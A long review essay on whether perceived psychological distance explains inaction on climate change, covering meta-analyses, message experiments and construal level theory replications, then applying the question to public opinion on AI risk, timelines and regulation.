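*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior* (2026) combines 20 studies of eco-anxiety (distress about the state of the environment). In *Climate change action as a project of identity* (2021), Vesely, Masson and colleagues used 188 articles to examine how far people see nature, a place, a group or green behaviour as part of who they are.

*Efficacy Beliefs and Natural Resource Conservation* (Scaglioni, Albertoni and colleagues, 2026) pooled 50 studies of three related beliefs. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that she can do something, such as use less water. Response efficacy is her belief that doing it helps. Collective efficacy is a group's belief that its members can achieve something together.

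The table lists the pooled correlations from strongest to weakest, ignoring minus signs. Where researchers reported intentions and behaviour separately, it gives the figure for behaviour.

| Predictor | *r* | Studies | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing oneself as someone who acts in green ways | .56 | 64 | Climate-friendly behaviour | Vesely and colleagues, 2021 |
| Feeling connected to nature | .52 | 54 | Climate-friendly behaviour | Vesely and colleagues, 2021 |
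| Identifying with a green group | .51 | 11 | Climate-friendly behaviour | Vesely and colleagues, 2021 |
| Self-efficacy | .41 | 24 | Conserving natural resources | Scaglioni and colleagues, 2026 |
| Response efficacy | .34 | 11 | Conserving natural resources | Scaglioni and colleagues, 2026 |
| Identifying with a place | .32 | 16 | Climate-friendly behaviour | Vesely and colleagues, 2021 |
| Collective efficacy | .28 | 12 | Conserving natural resources, intended or actual | Scaglioni and colleagues, 2026 |
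| Psychological distance | −.24 | 40 | Climate action | Langlais and colleagues, 2026 |
| Eco-anxiety | .24 | 20 | Pro-environmental behaviour | *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior*, 2026 |
| Hope | .18 | 39 | Action, intentions, policy support or seeking information | *Hopium or empowering hope?*, 2023 |
| Identifying with any other group | .15 | 51 | Climate-friendly behaviour | Vesely and colleagues, 2021 |

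Psychological distance predicts climate action as well as eco-anxiety does, slightly better than hope and slightly worse than collective efficacy. Several factors predict action better, which is a reason not to treat distance as the main barrier, although the comparison unfairly favors some of them.

The strongest predictor in the table, seeing oneself as someone who acts in green ways, nearly describes the outcome itself. A woman who cycles to work, buys second-hand clothes and rarely eats meat will probably see herself that way because she already does these things. The correlation of .56 is therefore weak evidence about what would lead someone else to start. Vesely and colleagues also corrected their correlations for unreliable questions, which made the correlations larger. A similar correction could bring the correlation for distance to about −.34, similar in size to the one for identifying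 with a place.

The two rows on groups are the table's closest measures of social norms. People who identify with a group that supports climate-friendly behaviour tend to behave that way themselves (.51). The link is much weaker for groups with no particular connection to the environment (.15). Perhaps a group's expectations matter more than belonging to a group. But environmental groups also attract people who were already acting, which probably explains some of the difference.

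The efficacy figures don't measure climate action in general. Scaglioni and colleagues counted only direct efforts to save or restore water, energy, soil, forests and wildlife. They left out petitions and any scale that included diet, transport or recycling. Ten of the 24 studies linking self-efficacy to behaviour took place in Iran, seven of them among farmers. A farmer who saves water in a drought is protecting his own crops, and his confidence that he can save it may depend mostly on his irrigation equipment. The correlation could be quite different for someone in London deciding whether to fly.

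Correlations also vary widely around these averages. For eco-anxiety, the 95 percent prediction interval (the range in which the true correlation in a new study would probably fall) runs from −.22 to .61. If true correlations follow a bell curve, roughly one in seven is negative. Eco-anxiety was more strongly correlated with public action such as activism (.36) than with private behaviour (.22).

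The link between hope and climate action depends on what people are hopeful about. People who felt hopeful when they thought about actions they could take tended to do more (a correlation of .40), while those whose hope rested on climate change not being a serious problem tended to do less (−.40). A scale that mixed the two could easily produce a correlation near zero, and distance scales that merge several beliefs have the same weakness.

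None of these correlations is much better evidence of causation than the one for distance. All the purely correlational studies of hope, for example, measured hope and engagement at the same time. Efficacy may partly result from action, because someone who has cut her water use has learned that she can. It may also result from worry. *Evidence for motivated control* describes the idea that people distressed by climate change are motivated to believe they can help, though its authors expect this belief to encourage action in turn.

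### Other messages do little better

Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, pooled experiments in which some Americans received a message about climate change and a control group did not. The messages covered topics such as the scientific consensus, religion, morality, national security and the economy, and some were meant to make climate change feel closer.

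| What the experimenters tried | Average effect (*d* or *g*) | Number pooled | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making climate change feel closer | about .06 (*r* = .03) | 34 studies | Climate action | Langlais and colleagues, 2026 |
| Climate messages of many kinds | .08 | 69 samples | Attitudes, such as belief, worry and policy support | Rode and colleagues, 2021 |
| The same messages, policy support only | .01 | 34 samples | Support for climate policy | Rode and colleagues, 2021 |
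| Making people more hopeful | .08 | 24 studies | Action, intentions, policy support or seeking information | *Hopium or empowering hope?*, 2023 |

All of these effects are tiny. An effect of .08 means that about 52 of 100 people who got the message would score above the typical person, compared with about 48 of 100 who didn't.

The comparison makes the other messages look better than they should, because attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. In the experiments that Rode and colleagues pooled, messages raised belief that climate change is happening by .12 but support for climate policy by only .01. Policy support is the only one of their outcomes that counts as climate action in most research on distance.

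Messages that reduced distance did slightly better than average in the same data, with an effect of .13 on attitudes. Rode and colleagues named them among the three most promising types, along with emotional and religious messages. However, the figure comes from only six samples, and Rode and colleagues advise readers in a note to ignore estimates based on so little data. They also found no statistically significant difference between types of message, so their results don't justify either preferring messages about distance or singling them out as a failure.

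A few paragraphs can evidently have some effect on attitudes, even on a subject as familiar as climate change, at least when they tell people that a frightening problem may not be real. In fourteen of the studies that Rode and colleagues found, messages designed to make people doubt climate change shifted attitudes by −.29, more than three times as much as the messages in favour.

A more likely explanation is that messages change the belief they target but have less effect on anything else. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found that telling people how many scientists agree that humans are changing the climate reduced misperceptions of that consensus (*d* = 0.47, 10,527 participants) but only slightly increased belief in climate change itself. Any effect on action would probably be smaller still, because action is at least one step further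 from the belief the message targets.

Hope follows a similar pattern. The average message raised hope by 0.31 standard deviations, and hope has a correlation of .18 with engagement. Multiplying the two gives an expected effect of about .06, close to the .08 that the experiments found. The same calculation can reconcile the two results for distance, but for hope the researchers could also check whether the messages that raised hope most also raised engagement most. After excluding one extreme result, they found that these messages did not. Such messages may therefore work for some reason other than raising hope, and a similar check might show the same for reducing distance.

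The rows in this table are not strictly comparable either. Rode and colleagues included only Americans, and their control groups received no climate message. The hope meta-analysis used a neutral message about climate change as the comparison where one was available. Many experiments on distance compare a near message with a far one, so they don't show how the near one compares with a neutral message or no message. Effects of .06 and .08 are therefore too close to rank.

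Short climate messages often fail to raise action, so such a failure tells us little about distance in particular. Other kinds of intervention may do better. Rode and colleagues contrast their result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Osbaldiston and Schott, which found an average effect of .45 for interventions aimed at pro-environmental behaviour.

### The alternative: telling people that they can help

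Critics of proximising often recommend raising people's sense of efficacy instead. They argue that most people already know climate change is happening but doubt that they can do anything useful about it. A commuter who has just read about floods in her own city may still think that taking the bus would make no difference. Telling her how much it would cut her emissions might change her mind, but telling her that the floods are close would not.

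The correlations seem to support this advice, since all three kinds of efficacy predict action at least slightly better than distance does. But critics rightly object when campaigners treat a correlation between distance and action as proof that reducing distance will work. The same objection applies to efficacy, so randomised experiments should also have to show that increasing it raises action.

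The pooled experimental evidence is thin. The hope meta-analysis includes 12 messages about societal efficacy, meaning society's ability to deal with climate change. They described solar panels or new policies, or showed pictures of climate marches. Their average effect on engagement was .05, which was not statistically significant and no better than the figure for distance. These messages all came from studies of hope, so they may not represent every attempt to raise efficacy.

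Messages about personal efficacy had a larger average effect, .18, but there were only two of them, and the result (*p* = .07) is compatible with anything from no effect to one of nearly .4. One of the two told people that a government agency was likely to take ordinary citizens' comments into account. The difference between the two kinds of message makes sense, because hearing that society can solve a problem doesn't give any particular person a reason to help, and may even suggest that others are already dealing with it.

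Sinclair et al. tested efficacy against other approaches in a tournament whose themes were relevance, thinking about the future, and response efficacy. Vote Earth Now's *What behavioral strategies motivate climate action*, which describes a tournament with the same themes, reports that the efficacy interventions made people think their actions had more impact, but that this change in belief again did not consistently lead to action. Two relevance interventions, which asked people why climate headlines mattered to them or to people they knew, increased intentions to share news articles the most. Those tasks resemble proximising more than efficacy training.

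The best result for efficacy comes from *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (2026), which tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. The researchers chose the interventions from about 60 proposals, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The most consistently effective intervention told people that collective action had worked before and could again, and that taking part could make them feel good. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

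That is a large effect for a message. If it was a rise from 40 to 50 percent of participants, it would correspond to a *d* of about 0.22, nearly four times the average for distance. Chance is unlikely to explain much of it. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,700 people, and chance would seldom produce a difference of more than 3 or 4 points.

Still, this is the best outcome of the best of 17 interventions, so it would be unfair to compare it with the average of every experiment on distance. Proximising also looks better when judged by its best results, such as the six-country experiment in which it increased physical effort. The winning message combined evidence that collective action works with a promise that people would feel good, and they may have responded to the promise rather than the evidence. Researchers would have to test the message without the promise to find out.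 A message about what groups can achieve together also suits advocacy unusually well, but it might do nothing for other kinds of climate action, such as turning down the heating at home.

Efficacy, like distance, therefore lacks consistent support across studies. It has one strong result in a large experiment, but its pooled effects are either close to zero or too uncertain to rely on. Campaigners who want people to sign petitions or join groups have good reason to try the message that did best in that experiment, but the evidence doesn't support telling them in general that efficacy works and distance doesn't.

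Communicators may be able to discuss both local consequences and the power of collective action. Vlasceanu, who led the 63-country tournament, told Anthropocene Magazine in *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) that both are useful topics with someone who is still unsure about climate change. Her advice is about conversation, though, and none of the tournament's interventions got people to plant more trees.

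People may also gain more confidence from doing something than from reading that they can do it. Scaglioni and colleagues describe an Australian study in which people who felt able to take easy steps, such as running the washing machine only when full, were more likely to take harder ones nine months later, such as fitting taps that use less water. The hope meta-analysis found its largest effect, .49, for two programmes in which people did lengthy training or a computer simulation. These are apparently the same two studies that had no control group and only compared participants before and after. People who sign up for a long course on climate change may have been about to do more anyway, so only a randomised trial could show whether the course made the difference.

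## Construal level theory outside climate research

Findings about climate change can't show whether people neglect some other hazard because it feels remote. Anyone who claims that people neglect a new hazard for this reason has to rely, at least at first, on a general theory of how distance affects people. That theory is usually construal level theory, according to which people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely.

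Construal level theory clearly predicts that distance makes people think more abstractly. This is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether distance makes people less willing to act, on which the theory's prediction is less simple than campaigners tend to assume.

### What people weigh when they choose

Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, use an example to explain why distance and abstraction might be linked. Asking someone to "play a CD" only works when and where people have CDs, but asking them to play some music works almost anywhere. Abstract descriptions stay useful over longer distances, so we would expect people to use them more when thinking about distant things.

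This should affect choices by changing what people pay attention to. In the theory, an option's desirability is a central, abstract feature, and its feasibility is a secondary, concrete one. The theory therefore predicts that people give more weight to desirability when an option is distant and to feasibility when it is near.

Todorov, Goren and Trope tested this in 2007 with promotional campaigns that were either likely or unlikely to take place. Some campaigns had especially attractive content and others were especially easy to take part in. When the campaigns were unlikely, and so more distant, people were more willing to sign up for the attractive ones and less willing to sign up for the easy ones.

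Distance therefore raised willingness in one case and lowered it in the other. The same could happen with climate action. A homeowner who cares about emissions but dreads building work may agree to a heat pump installation next year, when she is thinking about the climate, but refuse one on Monday, when she is thinking about the dust. Her neighbour doesn't care about the climate, but his house is easy to convert and he qualifies for a large grant, so he would be more willing to have the work done on Monday than next year. Whether distance helps depends on whether a person's values or the practical details give the stronger reason to act.

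In the heat pump example, as in Todorov and colleagues' experiment, the action is distant, whereas the distance explanation concerns how distant the hazard is. A homeowner can fit a heat pump on Monday to help prevent floods in 2060, and it is not obvious which date should shape her thinking.

### Fear and scepticism

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) applied the theory to climate change in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*. They argued that making climate change seem closer should change what people's decisions depend on, but should not by itself make them more willing to act. In two experiments that varied how distant climate change seemed, people with a distant focus relied more on their scepticism when judging the risks and deciding what to support, while people with a near focus relied more on fear.

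This could change how a campaign affects two hypothetical voters, Maria and Tom. Maria is frightened of heatwaves but suspects that scientists exaggerate. Tom accepts the science completely but isn't worried. If they think of climate change as distant, Tom should support a carbon tax more strongly than Maria, because scepticism has more influence on support. If they think of it as near, fear has more influence, and Maria may support the tax more strongly than Tom. A campaign that makes climate change feel closer might then increase Maria's support and reduce Tom's, and an experiment that averaged the two would find no effect.

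The evidence for this account is mixed. Fear mattered more under a near focus when people reported their own level of fear, but not when the researchers manipulated fear experimentally. People who report more fear may differ in other ways, such as how much they know about climate change, so something other than fear could explain the pattern. Or the manipulation may have been too weak to frighten anyone much.

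Brügger and colleagues concluded that simply making climate change feel closer won't increase engagement, which fits the near-zero average effect in the later meta-analysis of climate experiments. But the average could be near zero either because the messages make some people more supportive and others less, or because they have almost no effect on anyone. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to predict in advance who will become more supportive and who less, and then check for both shifts.

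### A medium-sized effect from small studies

The theory looked well supported in 2015, when Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers. In 125 studies that measured abstraction directly, distance increased it by an average of *g* = .475, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In 179 studies of downstream consequences, meaning people's evaluations, predictions and behaviour, the average effect was *g* = .526.

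A positive number, such as the .526, meant that distance had shifted people in the direction the theory predicts, so it isn't evidence that distance reduces action. In an experiment like the one on promotional campaigns, rising interest in attractive offers and falling interest in easy ones would both count as positive. Many such results could strongly support the theory and still show no overall effect of distance on how much people do.

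The averages may also be too high. Soderberg and colleagues found signs that studies with small effects were missing, and a procedure that fills in the apparent gaps lowered the averages to .299 and .383. They preferred the uncorrected figures, partly because unreliable questionnaires make effects look smaller. They also found that effects had not shrunk over the years and were as large in independent laboratories as in studies by researchers trained by Trope or Liberman.

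These checks are less reassuring because the studies were small. The median experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants. With two groups of 35, a difference has to reach about 0.48 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is almost exactly the average that Soderberg and colleagues found. If journals published only the significant results of such experiments, the published average would be at least that large even if the true effect were tiny, and it would stay the same across years and laboratories.

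Alison Ledgerwood, who co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, has since accepted that it probably overestimated the effect (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*). *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a Replication Index blog post that re-examined the published statistics, went further and found no credible evidence for the theory, despite its many significant results. In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data and put the corrected effect on abstraction near zero. They also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced.

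A corrected estimate near zero does not prove that there is no effect. Replication Index, a blog critical of the theory, argues in *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* that the family of methods Maier and colleagues used can pull a real average effect towards zero. Since different corrections give such different answers, new data are more useful than further corrections.

### The multi-laboratory replication

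The Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR) began recruiting laboratories in March 2020. The announcement, *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project* (posted by Keil, 2020), cited possible publication bias and small samples as reasons for the project. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports the completed project's results, from 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. The paper is a registered report, and the final article came out in 2026.

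Each participant took part in one of four experiments, one for each dimension of distance. They read about everyday activities and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". The score was the number of abstract descriptions a person chose.

Two of the experiments repeated famous studies as closely as possible. The researchers found no suitable studies of social and hypothetical distance to repeat, so they adapted the same method to test those. In the table, a positive *d* means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

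| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original *d* | New *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Spatial | Living just outside one's own city | Living just outside a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | The activities of someone similar | The activities of someone very different | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
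| Hypothetical | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only temporal distance had a significant effect in the predicted direction, and that effect was less than a tenth the size of the original. People who imagined the activities next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined them tomorrow. The original study had 32 participants, but a new experiment would need about 4,900 for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08.

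The result for social distance is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this seems to be due to a flaw in the questionnaire. Separate raters found the abstract descriptions more flattering than the concrete ones, and participants apparently preferred flattering descriptions for people like themselves. After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect was 0.006.

Weak manipulations may explain many null results in climate experiments, but they are a less likely explanation here. Differences in how near or far participants rated the versions ranged from 0.98 standard deviations for time to 1.98 for likelihood. Results also varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, so it is unlikely that the theory worked well in some laboratories despite the low averages.

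### What the theory's defenders say

A reply in the same journal, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blames the failure on how CLIMR tested the theory. The problems it alleges include inattentive participants, non-native speakers, poor translations, weak or confusing manipulations, and manipulation checks that did not check the actual manipulations.

Inattention can't explain much. About 17 percent of participants failed a question about what they had been asked to imagine, but leaving them out barely changed the estimates. The effect of temporal distance stayed at 0.08, though it was no longer statistically significant. Bad translations should have weakened the effects more in some languages than in others, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that language or country affected the results.

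The complaint that the manipulations were weak is more convincing. To check them, CLIMR had each participant rate a version from an experiment they had not taken part in. The answers show that next year feels farther away than tomorrow, but not that participants kept next year in mind while choosing descriptions. The original study of temporal distance used much the same instructions, but first had people describe seven activities in their own words. CLIMR dropped that task because its reviewers advised against it and analysing so many written answers would have been impractical. Writing about the activities may have made the original participants think harder about the date.

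The experiment by Sánchez and colleagues gives this idea some support. Students entered the date one day or one year ahead, then spent a full minute imagining their lives at that time before choosing descriptions. In the preregistered analysis of the 485 students who passed the checks, those who imagined next year chose 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined tomorrow (*d* = .276). For example, 79 percent of those who imagined next year described reading as "gaining knowledge," compared with 63 percent of those who imagined tomorrow.

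A true effect slightly above 0.10 would fit both results, because the confidence interval for Sánchez and colleagues' estimate begins at about 0.10 and CLIMR's ends at 0.16. In the reply to CLIMR, a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication also both show an effect of temporal distance. It is therefore reasonable to believe that imagining a later date makes people's thinking a little more abstract, especially if they take time over it. The evidence for the other three dimensions is much weaker.

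Other replications give little reason to expect larger effects elsewhere in the literature:

- Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) made two close attempts to reproduce the finding that people think more abstractly about unlikely events. Both failed, with 115 and 120 participants, although the originals had reported success with 20 and 34.
- Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to find out why one team had found harsher judgments of distant wrongdoing and another team the opposite. In four large studies, they found no systematic effect of temporal distance, although social distance worked as the first team had reported.
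- SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference talk, describes replications of 20 published studies that the researchers selected at random. With 6,513 participants in total, 19 of the 20 failed, and the average effect was below *r* = .10.

The audit is particularly useful because it selected studies at random, which rules out the objection that critics picked the weakest ones. One success in 20 is also roughly what chance would produce at the usual significance threshold. But a conference summary omits most of the details needed to judge the replications, so CLIMR is still the better evidence.

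### From abstract thinking to action

CLIMR's results raise a problem for the larger effects on choices and behaviour that Soderberg and colleagues reported, although CLIMR did not measure whether distance affects behaviour and can't directly show that it doesn't. If moving an activity from tomorrow to next year makes thinking only 0.08 standard deviations more abstract, the extra abstraction can change behaviour by at most 0.08 standard deviations, even if abstraction alone determined how people behave. The average effect on downstream consequences that Soderberg and colleagues reported in 2015 was more than six times that.

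Some of the earlier effects may be inflated. Distance may also influence choices in ways unrelated to abstraction. Or the questionnaire may miss most of the abstraction that matters, since it only contrasts why people do something with how they do it. The theory also covers other kinds of abstraction, such as thinking in broad categories. Still, in earlier tests, questionnaire scores differed greatly (*d* = 1.42) when researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely.

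In the two surveys and one experiment by Wang and colleagues, even the link between distance and abstraction was missing for climate change. How distant people found it was unrelated to how abstractly they thought. One measure of abstraction was the same kind of questionnaire about everyday activities, which may reveal little about how a person pictures climate change. But in the first survey, they also asked people to guess the highest and lowest values for quantities such as the water used in a shower, on the theory that abstract thinkers give wider ranges. Half of those questions were about climate and the environment.

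The surveys were small, so they could easily have missed a correlation below about .20. Their other results were inconsistent. In one survey, people who saw climate change as more distant were less willing to make personal sacrifices, while abstract thinking predicted support for climate policy. In the other, distance did not predict willingness to make personal sacrifices, but there was some evidence that abstract thinking did.

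Wang and colleagues later suggested that the theory may not fit climate change well. Researchers developed it using simple tasks and treated construals as temporary. For example, a person can think of biodiversity loss as the extinction of the western black rhino and a moment later as ecological decline in general. Beliefs about climate change last longer and involve values, emotions and trust in the people who report on it. The same could be true of other large and politically contested hazards.

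The most direct general evidence on action comes from research on temporal framing, which compares messages about a behaviour's near consequences with messages about its distant ones. An anti-smoking leaflet, for example, might mention breathlessness this year or lung cancer in thirty years. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention*, a meta-analysis of these experiments, found that near messages were slightly more persuasive overall (*r* = .07, from 97 effects and 6,808 participants). They raised perceived risk (.10) and intentions (.07), but the meta-analysis found no effect on attitudes or behaviour.

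The overall effect is somewhat larger than in the climate experiments, though many of those experiments measured more demanding outcomes. The advantage was greater when messages named specific times and in campaigns against smoking and drinking. People who smoke or drink can avoid much of the harm to themselves by changing their behavior, but people who cut their emissions can't protect their own homes from floods that way. The result may therefore not apply to hazards that only collective action can reduce.

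Even the small effect on intentions may not support construal level theory, because discounting, a simpler idea, also predicts it. People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and most would rather have $100 today than $120 in a year. They also value uncertain rewards less. Wang and colleagues point out that both tendencies work against climate action, which has definite costs now and uncertain benefits later. Discounting gives a clearer reason than abstract thinking to expect inaction on a distant hazard, at least for temporal and hypothetical distance, and it doesn't depend on people picturing the hazard vaguely.

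Better evidence that distance makes thinking more abstract would therefore add little support to the distance explanation, because abstract thinking might not make people less likely to act. Suppose a large experiment showed that people think of an outbreak next month in terms of masks and closed schools, and of an outbreak in twenty years in terms of protecting the vulnerable. That result would support the theory, but the people thinking about protecting the vulnerable might be the ones who vote to build a vaccine factory.

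## Perceived distance and concern about AI: the direct evidence

Some people who want stronger controls on AI explain the public's apparent calm much as climate campaigners have explained inaction on warming. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ask why three years of prominent warnings that AI could wipe out humanity have not produced a mass movement. Part of their answer is that "the dangers of runaway AI are abstract". Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people struggle to relate it to their own lives, whereas a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming her child.

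Trippenbach and colleagues base this argument on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. The argument is close to the distance explanation, but it doesn't come from construal level theory or from research on how distant climate change feels. A finding about memory is weak support for a claim about what makes people sign petitions, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the effect operates for AI risk.

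They also give two other reasons for the lack of a movement. People avoid reminders of their own death, and they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be. If the first reason is important, making the danger feel closer could backfire by giving people even more reason to avoid thinking about it.

Nuclear war complicates the argument about abstractness. A full nuclear war has never happened either, yet Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about one, affected public opinion. They explain this by saying that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it was suggested after the fact, and a film could also affect opinion because it is frightening or because millions of people watch it at once.

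PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, makes a similar claim more briefly in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It writes that people who learn about extinction risks mostly carry on with their days, partly because of "the abstract nature of the problems". It cites no research for this explanation, which appears in a long list alongside fear of ridicule, denial and a feeling of powerlessness. It does recommend a form of proximising, reminding people that "humanity" means their friends, their family and themselves.

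Beyond these two examples, it is unclear how many people explain unconcern about AI this way. The explanation can be tested however popular it is, and the first thing to check is whether the public is unconcerned at all.

### Concern, priority and support for regulation

In polls from 2025, most respondents were concerned about AI's effects on society. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and 77 percent worried that it could be used to stir up political chaos. They also report a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

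About 60 percent of people also say they are concerned about humans losing control of AI, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. It is as high as the figures for jobs and relationships, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is too abstract to worry people. But some of these people may not have extinction in mind, so the figure may overstate concern about the most extreme outcome.

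People give AI a much lower priority when they have to rank it against other problems. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, people placed it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Polls that ask about AI alone can make concern look much higher. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they could agree with that without putting AI ahead of any other problem.

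Support for regulation is also broad. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 84 percent of Europeans in a 2025 poll said AI at work must be carefully managed to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. The question is about the workplace, so the result is weak evidence of support for measures against catastrophe. The evidence on those measures is older and comes from the United States, where *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found widespread support for slowing down and regulating advanced AI in surveys from 2021 to 2023.

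The public's inaction on AI therefore does not come from a lack of worry. A nurse in Leeds may tell a pollster that AI concerns her and that the government should regulate it, yet name hospital waiting lists and rent as the country's biggest problems and never have written to her MP about AI. She may rank AI low because it feels distant, or because waiting lists are a worse problem.

Voters seldom have to take sides on AI, which may also matter. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, and they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why. If parties don't fight over AI, people have fewer occasions to think of it as a political problem, even if they believe it is near.

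All the opinion figures here are at least a year old, and opinion could have changed since. They are still enough to rule out the idea that most people had no worries about AI in 2025.

### When people expect AI to cause harm

The best recent evidence on timing is about AI's future capabilities rather than its harms. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts, and 2028 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

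The public's forecasts for the near future were much closer to the experts'. All three groups expected AI to be able to complete tasks of between 3 and 4 hours at that success rate by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The public apparently expected progress to slow sharply after that, with AI taking another decade to get from 3 hours to 8. People who think this way may be well informed about current AI and still place its most serious dangers far in the future.

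Swedes also expect the most dramatic changes to be a long way off. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 adults in the second half of 2024 whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. Respondents expected medical breakthroughs in 6 to 10 years, but thought computers and robots that could do every job as well as a human were more than 20 years away.

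More of them doubted that these developments would happen at all. Only 28 percent expected AI to match humans at every job, 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 41 percent expected a major rise in unemployment. By contrast, 83 percent expected the medical breakthroughs. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than human-level AI, which is odd because the first would seem to require the second. Perhaps some respondents thought a machine could outwit governments without being able to do manual jobs such as cutting hair.

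The averages also hide large differences between groups of respondents. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers. They found that 47 percent were optimists, 42 percent had mixed feelings, and the rest were sceptics who expected little from AI, good or bad. Optimists had about an 11 percent chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65 percent for the mixed group.

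For many Swedes, then, the distance is mainly hypothetical. They doubt that superintelligence will ever come, much as some Americans think that climate change will never have effects. Telling these Swedes that superintelligence will come sooner would not address their doubt.

In Germany, however, the public saw AI catastrophe as more likely, and in that sense less remote, than experts did. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about AI, including on how likely each was to come true within ten years. The public rated "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" as more likely than the experts did, though members of the public may still have thought both unlikely.

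Earlier American surveys also found that people expected powerful AI soon. In a pilot study reported in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 44 percent chance that such AI would exist by 2027 and 62 percent by 2037, sooner than experts predicted at the time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* found that Americans expected sentient AI sooner in 2023 than they had in 2021. Whether the public expects AI sooner or later than experts do therefore depends on the year and the kind of AI in the question, and probably also on how firmly people hold their views about a date they rarely have to estimate.

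### Whom people expect AI to harm

On social distance, the 2025 polls hint that people rate their own risk from AI as lower than other people's, as they do with climate change. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work. But in a Pew survey of more than 5,200 American workers, only 32 percent thought it would mean fewer job opportunities for them personally in the long run. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures concern and the second measures expectations. A woman who thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will take her job could be concerned without expecting to lose it.

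Brauner and colleagues asked the same people to rate the risk to themselves and the risk to society, which should make for a better comparison. The two ratings were so strongly correlated that the researchers dropped risk to society from their analysis. But a strong correlation doesn't rule out a gap between the ratings. If everyone rated the risk to society exactly one point higher than the risk to themselves, the two ratings would still be perfectly correlated.

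Extinction risk is a special case, because anyone who believes that AI will kill everybody can't coherently expect to be safe. They might still feel that it will happen to a future generation, which would make it distant both in time and socially.

People who worry about AI harming others can still be politically active. The Seismic Foundation identified a group it calls World Guardians, who are almost twice as likely as the average respondent to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, though they feel their own jobs are fairly safe. They also vote and sign petitions often. However, the foundation defined this group partly by its members' worry and political activity, so we can't infer from it whether people who expect AI to harm others are generally more active.

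### Whether perceived distance predicts concern

Some surveys may measure both how distant AI harm feels to people and how much they worry about it, but the closest available evidence is less exact.

In the German study, people who thought the AI developments were more likely to happen within ten years also tended to see more risk in them (*r* = .21). The question combines time and likelihood, so a high score means AI feels closer on two of the four dimensions. The correlation is positive, as the distance explanation predicts, but it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

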